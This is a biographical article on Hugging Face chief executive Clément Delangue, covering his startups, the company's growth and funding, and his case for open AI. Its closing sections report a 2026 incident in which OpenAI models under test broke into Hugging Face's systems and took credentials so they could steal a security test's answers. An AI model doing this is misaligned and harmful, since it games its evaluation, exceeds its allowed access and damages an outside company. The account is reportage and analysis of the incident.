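# Clément Delangue: from French startups to chief executive of Hugging Face

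## Education and first startups, to 2016

Clément Delangue, a French entrepreneur, is the co-founder and chief executive of Hugging Face. The company, based in New York, runs a website where people publish, find and download AI models and the datasets used to build them. In *Fireside Chat with Datadog CEO Olivier Pomel* (June 2026), Delangue said Hugging Face had 15 million users and 3 million public models. Later that year the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion.

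A model is a program whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote out. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights. If the developer publishes them, the model has open weights, and anyone can download, run and modify it. Open source is an older term from ordinary software, where it means code under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. Under a strict definition, an open-source model needs more than published weights, because nobody can rebuild a model from scratch without the training data and training code. Delangue treats openness as a gradient. At the closed end, as he told Pomel, a customer sends an input, gets an output and knows nothing about what happened in between. At the open end, the developer publishes the datasets, weights and scripts. Most real work falls between the two.

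Young technology companies usually cover their early expenses by selling new shares to investors. Each sale is called a funding round, starting with a seed round, then Series A, Series B and so on. The share price implies a value for the whole company, called its valuation. If investors pay €1 million for a tenth of the shares, the valuation is €10 million.

### eBay and business school

Delangue comes from La Bassée, a small town in the far north of France, where his father owned a lawnmower shop. The fullest account of his youth is Sam Eifling's profile, *Open-Sourcing the Future of AI*. Eifling interviewed Delangue, but the profile is admiring throughout and its publisher, the venture capital firm Sequoia, is an investor in Hugging Face, so its judgements should be treated with some caution.

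As teenagers, Delangue and his older brother imported quad bikes and motorbikes and sold hundreds of them on eBay. At 16 he was also trying to sell tractors in his father's shop, but he could tell that the grown men he was selling to did not take him seriously. Online, nobody knew his age. "The internet was creating new rules for me," he told Eifling. ICT Mirror, a minor outlet, adds that the vehicles came from China, that he stored them in the shop, and that by 17 he was one of France's leading eBay sellers. The ranking may be true, but Eifling mentions only the hundreds of sales and would have had every reason to include it.

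Delangue's success as an eBay seller led to an internship at the company, according to his career interview in Internet History Podcast's *Clement Delangue of Hugging Face* (2025). ICT Mirror reports that he received the offer when he started at ESCP, a business school in Paris, which fits the order of events in the interview. Neither source gives a year.

He took a master's in management at ESCP. ESCP Alumni's *Clément Delangue (12), Alumnus of the Month* (2021) puts him in the class of 2012, the firmest date in this part of his life because it comes from the school's own network. He spent much of the degree elsewhere. According to Eifling, he moved from Paris to Madrid, then to Bangalore, and in the autumn of 2011 to University College Dublin. Improve the News' *Clement Delangue* names the first two hosts as Universidad Carlos III de Madrid and the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore,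 and credits him with degrees from both, while Eifling calls them study abroad. Both descriptions may be right, since an exchange can end in a second diploma, but the ESCP degree is the only one confirmed by a school's own page.

### UniShared and VideoNot.es

One Tuesday morning in Dublin, Delangue sat in a packed lecture hall for a guest lecture by the head of IBM Ireland. Bored and irritated, he started live-tweeting it. Hundreds of students were taking nearly identical notes, but none were sharing them with the person in the next seat or with anyone outside the university. According to Eifling, he began working on a solution in his dorm that night. The following summer, aged 23, he told a TEDx audience in Paris that "the classroom is a bubble" and presented his solution under the name UniShared.

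UniShared was built on Google's online documents. Outils Tice's *Unishared* (2012), a review on a French site about classroom technology, describes how it worked. A student registered, opened a set of notes for a lecture and invited others by email. Everyone typed into the same document, commented in the margin and talked in a chat window. The student then chose whether outsiders could edit the notes, only comment on them or only read them. The service was free, but users had to sign in through Facebook, which annoyed the reviewer.

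A reader commented under the review that Google Docs already did all of this without requiring a Facebook account. The reviewer agreed about the technology but replied that UniShared had gathered thousands of documents from classes and conferences around the world in one place, open to anyone, and that Google offered nothing like that. This is a fair answer, but it also means that UniShared's value depended almost entirely on how many people used it and how much they published, since any student could get the editing tools elsewhere.

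ESCP signed a partnership to promote UniShared to all its students, according to *Tsaap-Notes* (Silvestre, 2014), a paper by a doctoral student in Toulouse who was building his own note-taking tool. Silvestre also cites a 2012 interview in which Delangue, one of UniShared's three student co-founders, explained that in practice two or three students wrote during a lecture and the rest stayed out of the document to keep it from turning into a mess. In a hall of several hundred, nearly everyone was therefore only a reader. Silvestre had an interest in stressing this weakness, because his own tool gave each student separate short notes instead of one shared page, but the figure came from Delangue. Separate notes did not solve the problem either, since only ten of the 40 students in Silvestre's first trial wrote anything over four hours of lectures. Most students may not want to write notes for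 other people, whatever the software.

VideoNot.es, from the same startup, was a tool for taking notes on recorded lectures. Unlike UniShared, it was useful to one person working alone. A user signed in with a Google account, pasted in a video's address and typed notes beside the video as it played. The software linked each line to the moment in the video when the user typed it, and clicking the line later returned the video to that moment. The notes went into the user's Google Drive, and the user could share them or keep them private. MakeUseOf's *Learn How To Take Notes While Watching An Online Video* lists YouTube, Coursera, Udacity, Khan Academy and edX among the sites it was meant for.

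VideoNot.es was released by 16 April 2013, and probably not long before. The Next Web's *VideoNotes* (2013) presented it that day as a free web app from UniShared, "available now". Teesside University's *VideoNot.es* (2014) introduced it to staff and students more than a year later, in June 2014. The Canadian education writer Stephen Downes, who credits the tool to Delangue and Arnaud Breton, dates it only to "around four years" before his own undated note.

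In January 2018, Outils Tice added a note to its old review saying that the UniShared site no longer existed. About five years later, Eifling wrote that UniShared "remains available as an open source tool", which is hard to reconcile with the site's closure. The most likely explanation is that Eifling confused UniShared with VideoNot.es. Downes and Teesside University both describe VideoNot.es as open source, and Downes found its code on GitHub, the main site for sharing software, and the tool still working about four years after its release. If so, VideoNot.es was the first thing Delangue helped to release as open source, and it outlasted the company's main product.

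### Google's offer and Moodstocks

According to Eifling, UniShared helped Delangue win a job offer from Google, which he had by the time he graduated in 2012. He turned it down because he already felt more at home in small companies, and joined Moodstocks, a computer vision startup in Paris.

Moodstocks was founded in 2008. Tech.eu's *Moodstocks* lists only one funding round, a €500,000 seed round in December 2010. The company's app let shoppers point a phone at an item such as a book and see reviews and places to buy it. Developers called it a "Shazam for images", after the app that names a song from a few seconds of sound, according to *Google adds image recognition startup Moodstocks to ranks* (2016). Delangue worked on the product side, and the job was his first contact with machine learning, in which programs learn patterns from data.

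From that time, Delangue best remembers meeting Guy Kawasaki, who had made his name marketing Apple's computers and was signing books at a conference in Paris. Delangue described the app, but Kawasaki did not believe him. As Delangue recalls, Kawasaki objected that nobody could write enough rules to cover all the objects in the world. Delangue pointed his phone at Kawasaki's water bottle, and the app named the brand and brought up reviews of it, including a gushing one by a colleague of Delangue's at Moodstocks.

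Delangue recalled being struck less by the app working than by its connecting two strangers, a French engineer and a Silicon Valley celebrity who turned out to like the same water. UniShared was also meant to connect strangers, and Eifling emphasizes this continuity. Delangue was looking back after a decade in which he had built a company on the same idea, so his account may have become neater over time.

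Kawasaki's objection was about recognising any object at all. Eifling presents the demonstration as an answer to it, but the app probably just identified the printed label on a bottle of branded water by matching it against stored pictures of labels. According to a 2016 Moodstocks statement that survives in Yole Group's *Moodstocks is joining Google*, the company introduced image recognition that ran on the phone in 2012. It began work on recognising objects, with deep learning (machine learning that uses large layered networks), about two and a half years before the statement, so around the start of 2014. Delangue had left by then. The later system was much closer to what Kawasaki had doubted. CIO's *Google buys sneaker-scanning machine learning company Moodstocks* describes software that combined phone video with readings of the phone's movement to work out an object's shape in three dimensions,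 and that could tell apart some 15,000 types of sneaker.

The dates of Delangue's job at Moodstocks are uncertain, which affects the story about Google. Eifling writes that he took the job after graduating in 2012 and left that same year, so he would have stayed a few months at most. A summary of his CV on the profile site Lessie AI lists the job as running from March 2011 to February 2012, which would put all of it before his graduation.

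The earlier dates are better supported. Eifling gives the same year for Delangue's departure. Delangue also presented UniShared in the summer of 2012, the service was attracting users and reviews that December, and the startup released VideoNot.es by the following April, which left little time for a new full-time job in between. But the CV dates include his term in Dublin, so he cannot have spent all those months working in Paris. The Internet History Podcast interview also covers UniShared before Moodstocks, though people do not always describe their careers in chronological order. He probably worked at Moodstocks in 2011 and early 2012, either part-time or with an interruption for study.

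On that reading, he cannot have turned down Google at graduation to join Moodstocks, because he had already worked there and left. He may still have refused the offer for the reason Eifling gives, a taste for small companies, which would make sense in someone who had just worked at one and was running another. But he would then have turned Google down for his own company, UniShared.

Google announced in July 2016 that it was buying Moodstocks for an undisclosed sum, and Moodstocks said it would shut down its image recognition tools, according to The Register's *Google buys French startup* (2016). The article also raised the possibility that Google mainly wanted the staff. Speaker biographies of Delangue, such as Qualcomm's *Clement Delangue Bio*, mention the sale, which came four years after he left the company.

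### Mention and the move to New York

Delangue's next employer was Mention, which started in 2012 and made browser-based software for what marketers call social listening. A company enters its own name or a competitor's, and the software watches the web and social media and reports where the name appears and what people are writing about it. A profile on the job site Welcome to the Jungle, from well after Delangue's time at Mention, lists more than 50 employees in Paris and New York and over 750,000 users.

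Delangue worked on product and marketing at Mention, and the job took him to New York. The date of the move is unclear. He told Pomel in June 2026 that he had been in the United States for 15 years, but in 2011 he was in Dublin and Mention did not yet exist, so he was presumably rounding up. If he moved for Mention, he arrived in 2012 at the earliest, and more likely after the release of VideoNot.es in 2013.

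Eifling writes that between Moodstocks and 2016 Delangue worked for "a handful of startups that all got acquired". *Why the Future of AI is Open Not Closed* (2023), 20VC's page for a podcast on which he appeared, mentions only two startups, both later acquired. Two is the safer number, since his biographies name only Moodstocks and Mention. He was an employee at both, and UniShared was his one attempt at starting his own company. By 2016 he wanted to try again. In New York he teamed up with Julien Chaumond, an engineer he had known for years, and soon afterwards with Thomas Wolf, to start what became Hugging Face.

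## Founding Hugging Face, changing its product and raising money, 2016–2023

### Three founders and a chatbot

When Delangue and Chaumond decided to build something together, Chaumond was working at the French economy ministry. The two signed up for an online Stanford engineering class and, according to Eifling, formed a study group of about three dozen people. One member was Wolf, who played in a band with Chaumond and had trained as a scientist before becoming a patent lawyer. By the end of the class, Delangue and Chaumond had asked him to work with them.

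Delangue became chief executive, Chaumond chief technology officer and Wolf chief science officer. These roles matched the strengths that Salesforce Ventures, a later investor in the company, praised in *Welcome, Hugging Face!* (2023): "Clem's business acumen, Julien's engineering skills, and Thomas' research background."

The founders began in New York partly because Delangue already lived there and partly because of Betaworks, a New York investment firm that ran Botcamp, a programme for chatbot startups. Delangue and Chaumond joined Botcamp in 2016. Borthwick (2026), in *Hugging Face + Nvidia*, recalls that Betaworks, the company's first investor, urged them to incorporate in the United States because raising money would be easier there. After Botcamp, it urged them to stay in New York, where the market was more mature. Betaworks also introduced them to European investors, but nearly all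 the money they raised was American.

Their product was a chatbot. Delangue wanted a program that people would talk to for fun, and he found Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa, which answered questions and set reminders, "extremely boring". VentureBeat's *Hugging Face launches app to be your AI friend* covered the public release in March 2017, when the company had five employees. The app, which shared its name with an emoji, used a person's tone and choice of words to pick a news topic to chat about or an animated picture to send. Delangue compared it to a pet. He told Alworth, in *Could A.I. Replace Pets and Friends*, that he expected everyone to eventually chat with an AI all day, and that teenagers were just the first to adopt it.

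At launch, Delangue wrote in Product Hunt's *Hugging Face* that a few thousand teenagers had exchanged more than a million messages with the app in six months of private testing, and that over 30% of users had expressed some emotional connection to it, with phrases like "I love you". VentureBeat reported 50 interactions a day, presumably per active user. If an interaction is one message, a million messages come to about 20,000 days of use, or roughly a week each for 3,000 teenagers. The teenagers therefore seem to have used the app heavily, but most of them probably did not use it for long.

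Borthwick remembers users exchanging more than a million messages a day and the number of active users doubling each month. He places this soon after Botcamp's demo day in 2016, which cannot be right if the whole private test produced little more than a million messages. He is more likely describing the period after the public launch. At a million messages a day, reaching Eifling's total of over a billion would take nearly three years, so his figure is possible only if the app was still busy around 2019 or had much busier days than Borthwick describes.

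None of this produced revenue. Delangue told VentureBeat that the company had no plans to sell products or services through the app, and he told Alworth that it had enough money from investors not to worry about revenue for the next few years. During the private test, the team had tried to make the app's answers more accurate but found that accuracy did nothing to keep users coming back. Delangue told VentureBeat that they realized they had "made a mistake."

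Better language technology did not make the app more popular, which was awkward for a company whose strength was that technology. Developers, by contrast, wanted the most accurate language models they could get, and Hugging Face was already working with such models. A single chatbot needed several of them to extract information from a message, judge its sentiment and generate a reply.

### BERT

Hugging Face had published some of its code well before it changed its product. Chaumond told DagsHub, a company that makes tools for machine learning, that one of Hugging Face's first open-source releases, a program for linking pronouns to the people or things they refer to, had "some success". The release that changed the company came in 2018, with a model made by somebody else.

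In October 2018 Google researchers published a paper on BERT, a language model. They had trained it on a large amount of ordinary text by hiding some of the words and making the model predict them from the words on both sides. This expensive first stage is called pre-training. A developer can then fine-tune the model by training it a little further on a small set of examples for a particular task, such as answering questions. Devlin and Chang (2018) estimated in *Open Sourcing BERT* that fine-tuning a state-of-the-art question-answering system would take about 30 minutes on one of Google's specialised cloud processors, or a few hours on a single graphics processor.

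Around the end of the month, Google released the code and weights for TensorFlow, its own software framework for writing and running models. Many researchers preferred a rival framework, PyTorch, but they could not load Google's files directly into it. Someone had to rewrite every calculation in the network for PyTorch and convert the weights, and even a small discrepancy could spoil the results.

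Wolf took this on and spent a week on it, Chaumond told DagsHub. *PyTorch Pretrained BERT*, by Wolf, Sanh and Rault, describes the result as an "op-for-op" version, meaning it matches the original operation by operation. Delangue is not a listed author. The PyTorch version was available by 5 November, three days after Devlin and Chang's announcement. The company's account that it needed less than a week is therefore accurate if counted from the release of Google's code, which came weeks after the BERT paper.

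Google's version of BERT was free and open to anyone from the start, and Devlin and Chang had published instructions for using it. Hugging Face made BERT available to a large group of researchers in the software they already used, before most of them had got round to doing it themselves. Pat Grady, a partner at Sequoia, exaggerated when he told Eifling that Hugging Face's release let people use a cutting-edge language model and that this "just hadn't been possible before". When Grady asked what had inspired the release, Delangue replied that it "just seemed to be something a lot of people would like to use".

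### The Transformers library and the Hub

Borthwick says the founders decided to change the company's product at the time of the BERT release, and that they also published the original app's code. No account gives an exact date for the end of the chatbot business, but by December 2019 the press was describing it in the past tense.

In between, the BERT code had grown into a more general library. PyPI's *Repository of pre-trained NLP Transformer models*, a page on the main download site for Python software, describes an intermediate version, renamed pytorch-transformers, that covered seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-2. All seven used variants of the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers had introduced in 2017. In September 2019 Hugging Face renamed the library Transformers and added support for TensorFlow, so that it no longer favoured PyTorch.

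*Transformers* (Wolf, Debut and colleagues, 2019) describes how each model in the library has three parts. A tokenizer turns text into numbers, the transformer turns those numbers into a representation of what each word means in its context, and a "head" uses that representation for a task such as sorting documents or answering questions. The library gives every model the same commands, whoever made it, so a developer can often switch models by changing only the model's name in the code.

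This led to the Hub, a site for sharing models. Pre-training takes a lot of computing power, but one pre-trained model can be the starting point for many fine-tuned ones that each take much less, so it is wasteful for every team to keep its own copy or train its own from scratch. Anyone could open an account and upload a model. The site gave it a page and a permanent name, and anyone else could download it with two lines of code. Wolf and colleagues give the example of FlauBERT, a version of BERT trained on French. The page could also include a "model card" describing the training data and known biases, and a box for trying the model without installing anything.

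By 2020, users had uploaded 2,097 models and more than 400 outside contributors had worked on the library, according to the later version of the paper. Its examples of users include the research institute AllenAI, which uploaded SciBERT, a model for scientific text, and the software company Plotly, which wanted to summarise documents without training a model and found a suitable one to use on the Hub. By August 2023 the Hub had 500,000 models and 250,000 datasets, according to Bloomberg's *AI Startup Hugging Face Valued at $4.5 Billion After Raising Funding* (2023).

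The published record suggests that Delangue played a small part in the technical work. He is fifth of 22 authors on the Transformers paper, behind Wolf, two other engineers and Chaumond. He contributed mostly to the company and the community around it. According to Eifling, he acted as community manager himself, posting bug fixes on Twitter and helping users with problems. He later refused to hire anyone for the job because he thought other employees would then leave the work to that person. Instead, all of the company's roughly 160 employees in 2023 had access to its official Twitter and LinkedIn accounts.

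Delangue also explained the company's strategy to outsiders. In December 2019 he told VentureBeat, for its article *Hugging Face raises $15 million to build open source community*, that large technology companies released research code that was very hard to use and then neglected it. As an example, he said that Google had last updated BERT in May and that it had only 27 contributors, while Hugging Face's library had about 200. The comparison served his company's interests, but it identifies what Hugging Face was offering, which was the duller work of keeping Google's model usable.

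### BigScience

From 2021 to 2022 Hugging Face also helped make a very large model, BLOOM, through a research collaboration called BigScience. Hugging Face and French researchers in natural language processing started BigScience after winning a public grant of time on Jean Zay, a French state supercomputer. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters and covers 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) report in *BLOOM* that most models of this kind came from rich organisations, stayed private and worked mainly in English.

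More than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered, and hundreds of them contributed directly. In VentureBeat's *Fresh off $2B valuation, machine learning platform Hugging Face highlights open*, Delangue described the project as a collaboration "that we are leading", modelled on large projects in physics. Hugging Face's staff were central to it, and Wolf was one of the organisers, but Delangue does not appear in the long list of contributors. The arrangement was good for the company because French taxpayers paid for the computing, by far the hardest cost for a startup to meet.

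### How a company with free products earns money

Businesses can use the Transformers library under its licence without paying, and anyone can publish or download models on the Hub for free. Hugging Face makes its money by selling companies what they need after they choose a model.

Suppose a bank wants to sort customers' complaints by topic. An engineer there can download a model from the Hub and try it for free. The bank then wants to fine-tune the model on its own confidential complaints, keep the result private and run it for thousands of customers at all hours. It can do this itself, but it needs computers, security controls and the expertise to run them, all of which Hugging Face sells.

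SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Hugging Face raises $100M in funding at $2B valuation* (2022) lists the company's paid products at the time: a business edition of the Hub for private work, a tool called AutoTrain that automated training, a service that ran models on Hugging Face's rented computers, and software called Infinity that made models run faster. The Next Web's *Hugging Face built a $4.5 billion empire on free AI models* (2026) gives hosted computing prices from $0.03 an hour for a basic processor to $80 an hour for eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. A customer running the larger machine continuously for 30 days would pay $57,600, out of which Hugging Face has to cover the cost of the hardware.

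The free products therefore attract customers, as advertising and salespeople do for other companies. They are also the main weakness of the business model, because a capable customer can use everything that is free and rent its computers from Amazon or Google. Hugging Face needs only a small share of its users to pay, but for its first four years it did not try to get them to.

Hugging Face began charging in about September 2020. Six months later, it had more than 100 business clients, including Bloomberg and Qualcomm, according to VentureBeat's *Hugging Face triples investment in open source machine learning models*. A spokesperson said the company had taken in more cash than it spent in the first months of 2021. It had only 30 employees to pay. Revenue for 2021 was reportedly still under $10 million. By August 2023, Delangue claimed 10,000 paying customers, while Salesforce Ventures reported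 over two million users. Most users clearly paid nothing, though the two figures do not give an exact share because one customer may be a company with hundreds of users.

### Funding rounds

Hugging Face spent most of these years living partly on investors' money. Its rounds up to August 2023 were as follows.

| Round | Date | Amount | Lead investor | Valuation | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
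| First seed (pre-seed) | 2016 to early 2017 | $1.2 million | None named; Betaworks invested first | Not published | $1.2 million |
| Seed | By 2018 | $4 million | A.Capital | Not published | $5.2 million |
| Series A | December 2019 | $15 million | Lux Capital | Not published | $20.2 million |
| Series B | March 2021 | $40 million | Addition | Not published | $60.2 million |
| Series C | May 2022 | $100 million | Lux Capital | $2 billion | $160.2 million |
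| Series D | August 2023 | $235 million | Salesforce Ventures | $4.5 billion | $395.2 million |

Delangue told Bloomberg in August 2023 that the company had raised a total of $395 million, and the individual rounds add up to almost exactly that amount. VentureBeat's earlier totals ($20 million in 2019, $60 million in 2021 and $160 million before the last round) are also consistent with these rounds, so probably no large round is missing.

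The dates of the early rounds are less certain. Borthwick writes that A.Capital invested early in 2017, alongside SV Angel and the basketball player Kevin Durant. But Delangue's launch post that March names only Betaworks, SV Angel and Durant as investors, and Borthwick dates the A.Capital round to 2018 in his caption to a picture of a tweet. Alworth, who reported the $4 million as recent news, dated the first $1.2 million to the previous year. Borthwick most likely conflated two rounds.

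Investors in the Series A were backing Hugging Face for its software, which more than 1,000 companies were using, rather than for its chatbot. They included Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. Lux Capital, which led the round, argued in *Our Investment in Hugging Face* that nearly every job involves text while few involve images, so the market for language software should be larger than the one for computer vision.

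By the Series B, Delangue had to decide whether to sell Hugging Face. "We've always had acquisition interests from Big Tech and others," he told VentureBeat, adding that it was good to have independent companies. He did not name the potential buyers or their prices, and it is hard to know how serious they were. The company was cash-positive, which must have made it easier to turn them away.

Hugging Face raised its Series C in one week at a valuation of $2 billion, more than 200 times its reported revenue of the year before. That price makes sense only as a bet that the Hub would become as central to machine learning as GitHub is to ordinary software, which was how Delangue described the plan.

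Delangue had not intended to raise money in 2023. VentureBeat's *Hugging Face gets a $235M group hug led by Salesforce* (2023) reports his explanation that the company had met its yearly targets before the summer and outside investors were showing interest. Salesforce led the $235 million round, which also included Google, Amazon, Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Qualcomm, IBM and Sound Ventures. VentureBeat gave the valuation as $4 billion, but Bloomberg reported $4.5 billion, a figure that came from the company.

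Bloomberg's wording suggests that the $4.5 billion valuation includes the new money. If so, the investors bought about 5.2% of the company (235 ÷ 4,500), the existing business was worth $4.265 billion, and someone who owned 10% before the round owned about 9.5% after it. If the valuation excludes the new money, the company was worth $4.735 billion after the round and the investors' share was just under 5%.

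Hugging Face sold another 5% in its Series C, on the same assumption. High valuations let Delangue raise $335 million across the two rounds while reducing each earlier shareholder's stake by only about a tenth.

Delangue said the 2023 money came with "no strings attached, no commitment". Nine investors split about 5.2% of the company, and several of them were rivals in chips or cloud computing, so none could have gained much control through the shares from that round alone. Some could still have had influence in other ways. Google and Amazon used the Hub and also sold AI services that competed with Hugging Face's own, and many Hugging Face customers ran their models on Nvidia chips.

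## Public recognition and his case for open AI

### Congress and the honours lists

On 22 June 2023, two months before the Series D, Delangue testified to the science committee of the US House of Representatives. He had spent years encouraging developers to share their models, a practice that lawmakers could restrict. In his opening statement, quoted in VentureBeat's *Hugging Face CEO tells US House open source AI is extremely aligned*, he called open science and open-source AI "extremely aligned with the American values and interests". *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) lists four other witnesses, including Shahin Farshchi, a general partner at Lux Capital, which had led two of Hugging Face's funding rounds.

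Delangue's prepared statement, *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue* (2023), is more guarded than the opening line. He conceded that a fully open system "can attract malicious actors", while a fully closed one can hide illegal or harmful data from researchers and auditors. He proposed a middle course that combines detailed documentation, limits on who may download sensitive models, licences that forbid certain uses, and community moderation. He also asked for more funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that writes technical standards, to help it measure AI's risks.

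His best example of safety research that relied on openness was watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in a model's text so that software can recognise it as machine-made. Researchers at the University of Maryland had studied it using OPT, a language model that Meta had released. He did not mention that anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave the watermark out, which weakens the example.

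Delangue also cited a Stanford study that scored developers against a draft of the European Union's AI Act. BigScience, the collaboration behind BLOOM, was the only developer to score above 75%, while Anthropic and several others scored below 25%. Many of the requirements concerned disclosure, which favored a project that published nearly everything. The score is good evidence that outsiders could examine BLOOM, but little evidence that it was safer to use.

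That September, Delangue appeared in TIME's first list of influential people in AI, *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2023* (2023). Jacobs introduced it on 7 September in *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI* (2023) as a mix of leaders, policymakers, artists and entrepreneurs. Six days later, Delangue attended the Senate's inaugural AI Insight Forum at the Capitol (Mintz, *Leader Schumer Holds the Senate's Inaugural AI Insight Forum*, 2023), the first of nine planned listening sessions. Lazzaro had already criticised the Senate in *The U.S. government is getting serious about understanding A.I* (2023) for limiting who could take part. The forum was private, so his House testimony is the better guide to what Delangue was telling Congress that year. AI Magazine's *Top 100 Leaders 2026* (2026) ranked him 28th.

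### AI as software, and who controls it

Delangue sees AI as a new way of building software, not as a being with a mind. He used this view to explain the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026. In an August interview (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2026), he compared an AI agent (a model that carries out a series of actions by itself) to a dishwasher. People let a dishwasher run without checking every step, and they have a problem if it leaks or they put in the wrong product. He said OpenAI's engineers had built an autonomous system and made some mistakes.

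The comparison is useful because it puts responsibility on the company that built the system, but it is too comforting, since a leaking dishwasher does not look for another way to clean the plates. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to solve a security test and instead broke into another company to steal the answers. A program can do that without being conscious, and calling it software does not make it easier to predict.

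The danger Delangue stresses most is that a few companies will control AI. In mid-2026 he said that keeping models closed creates an "asymmetry of power", according to a biographical note accompanying Relentless' *China, Robotics, & Open-Source AI* (2025). A company that only rents out access to its model decides who may use it, for what and at what price, and can later change those terms, whereas a customer who has the weights can keep using the model regardless. In July he argued for competition over consolidation in an interview with the venture capital firm a16z, *Hugging Face's CEO on Open Source AI* (Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026).

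Open weights do much more to spread the use of models than the ability to make them. BLOOM needed a state supercomputer, and most people who download open models depend on a few developers who can afford to train them and may stop publishing at any time. If they did, existing copies would survive but slowly become outdated. Much of the open-model world also relies on Hugging Face's website, which Nvidia has since agreed to buy, so Hugging Face is another point of concentration.

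His other main argument is that openness lets outsiders inspect models and correct them. A researcher with the weights can run tests that the developer never thought of or would not have allowed, and can retrain the model to remove a fault. This is an advantage, though a smaller one than with ordinary open-source code. Nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads code, so inspection mostly means testing. Retraining also creates a new file without removing the old one, so anyone who prefers the faulty version can keep it.

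Delangue is also suspicious of companies that advertise the dangers of their own products. On 29 June 2026, in Bloomberg Technology's *Hugging Face CEO Weighs In on Anthropic AI Model's 'Dangerous' Label*, he suggested that calling Anthropic's Mythos model "too dangerous" may be good marketing. A model can still be dangerous when the label is also good marketing. Within about two weeks, another company's unreleased model was inside Hugging Face's servers.

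### Why he thinks America is losing ground to China

In June 2025 Delangue argued that American laboratories were each paying separately for the same expensive training, while Chinese ones such as DeepSeek shared the cost by publishing their results, according to TBPN Digest's *Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue on hitting 10M developers* (2025). For example, if five laboratories plan to try an idea that doesn't work, and the first to try it publishes the result, the other four can spend their money on something else instead of paying for the same failure.

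By August 2026, Delangue was making his case more strongly. *American models broke into Hugging Face* (Stan, 2026) reports that he told CNBC Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over the past year, more than those of any other country. He blamed American laboratories for "building in silos". He said China was already dominating open models, and that he would not be surprised if it had the most capable models of any kind by the end of 2026 or in 2027.

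The download figures support the claim about open models but are very weak evidence about the frontier. People use closed models from OpenAI or Anthropic without downloading them, so the count excludes those models. A country that publishes more of its models also tends to get more downloads, even if its best model is worse. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese startup Moonshot, is better evidence for his forecast. It rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's products, according to ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026).

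Anthropic explains Chinese progress differently. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight*. If Chinese laboratories have gained a lot by distilling American models, sharing with one another explains less of their success. Delangue did not address distillation in the CBS interview. Distillation is not a simple argument against open weights, because it requires only a model's answers, which closed companies sell to the public. Both sharing and distillation may well have helped the Chinese laboratories.

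Delangue's argument about silos has a gap. If American laboratories published more, Chinese ones could read their work too. He needs to show that Americans would gain more from each other's work than they would lose by sharing it with foreign competitors, and his figures do not show this. He could reasonably reply that Americans already benefit from Chinese openness for free, as his own company did in July 2026.

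### The July 2026 intrusion

An autonomous AI system moved through part of Hugging Face's internal infrastructure for four and a half days that month. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), before it knew whose system it was. The system had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with the public models. On 21 July, according to Sherman's *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (2026), OpenAI announced that the attack came from two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one. OpenAI had been testing them with their safeguards turned off.

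Hugging Face's security team wanted an AI model to go through a log of more than 17,000 events, rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. The team first tried leading commercial models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own computers. The company says the model did in hours what would usually take days, and that none of the stolen credentials or attack data left its systems.

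Delangue told CBS that the company had used an "American version of a Chinese model", which Nvidia had modified. The disclosure names only Z.ai's original, perhaps because the modified version is built on the same basic model. He added that being able to modify and host open models helps make them safe, wherever they come from. Running a model on one's own properly isolated machines stops it from sending data to its developer. But it does not remove a flaw or hidden behaviour that the original training put into the weights, and Nvidia's changes would remove one only if someone had looked for it.

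"We defended ourselves with an open model," Delangue said in the same interview. This is only loosely true. According to the disclosure, GLM-5.2 analysed the attack. A separate monitoring system, which also used a language model, had raised the alarm, and staff closed the security hole, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. The Chinese state outlet 国际在线 went further than the disclosure in *抱抱脸CEO：在使用中国AI模型问题上 美国不要“自废武功* (2026), crediting the model with helping to stop the attack.

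The episode shows that a company may urgently need a model that no outside provider can switch off or filter, but not that the model had to be open. Anthropic or OpenAI could vet security teams in advance and loosen the filters for them, which would have solved the problem of refusals. But Hugging Face would still have had to send the credentials its attackers had collected to another company, and this privacy problem seems to me the stronger reason to keep an open model ready. Hugging Face also had the staff and hardware to run a large model at short notice, which many victims of an attack would lack.

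The team also did not publish a comparison of GLM-5.2 with other models, so the only evidence of its performance is the company's own account. The model's Chinese origin probably mattered only because a capable model was available from China. A comparable American open model should have worked just as well.

In its disclosure, Hugging Face advised defenders to have a vetted model ready before an incident, but said that the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that three days later David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, cited the incident while arguing against limits on American models for tasks that Chinese models would perform. Delangue soon drew wider conclusions. He opposed restricting American access to Chinese models because, as 国际在线 translated his answer, it would directly weaken defenders. He also told CBS that defenders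 need open models to remove the "asymmetry" between themselves and attackers.

This case does not clearly support that last argument. Hugging Face coped even though the two sides were not evenly matched. OpenAI's more capable model was unreleased, and Hugging Face responded with a model that anyone could download. Equal tools also do not guarantee equal results, because a defender has to guard every way in and an attacker needs only one.

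### What he wants from regulators

Delangue also concluded from the intrusion that controls on releasing models miss some of the danger. His CBS interviewer, Margaret Brennan, pointed out that the American government could review a model for 30 days before release. OpenAI's models, however, had escaped during development. He is right, though this shows only that somebody also needs to watch what happens inside the laboratories, not that release controls are useless.

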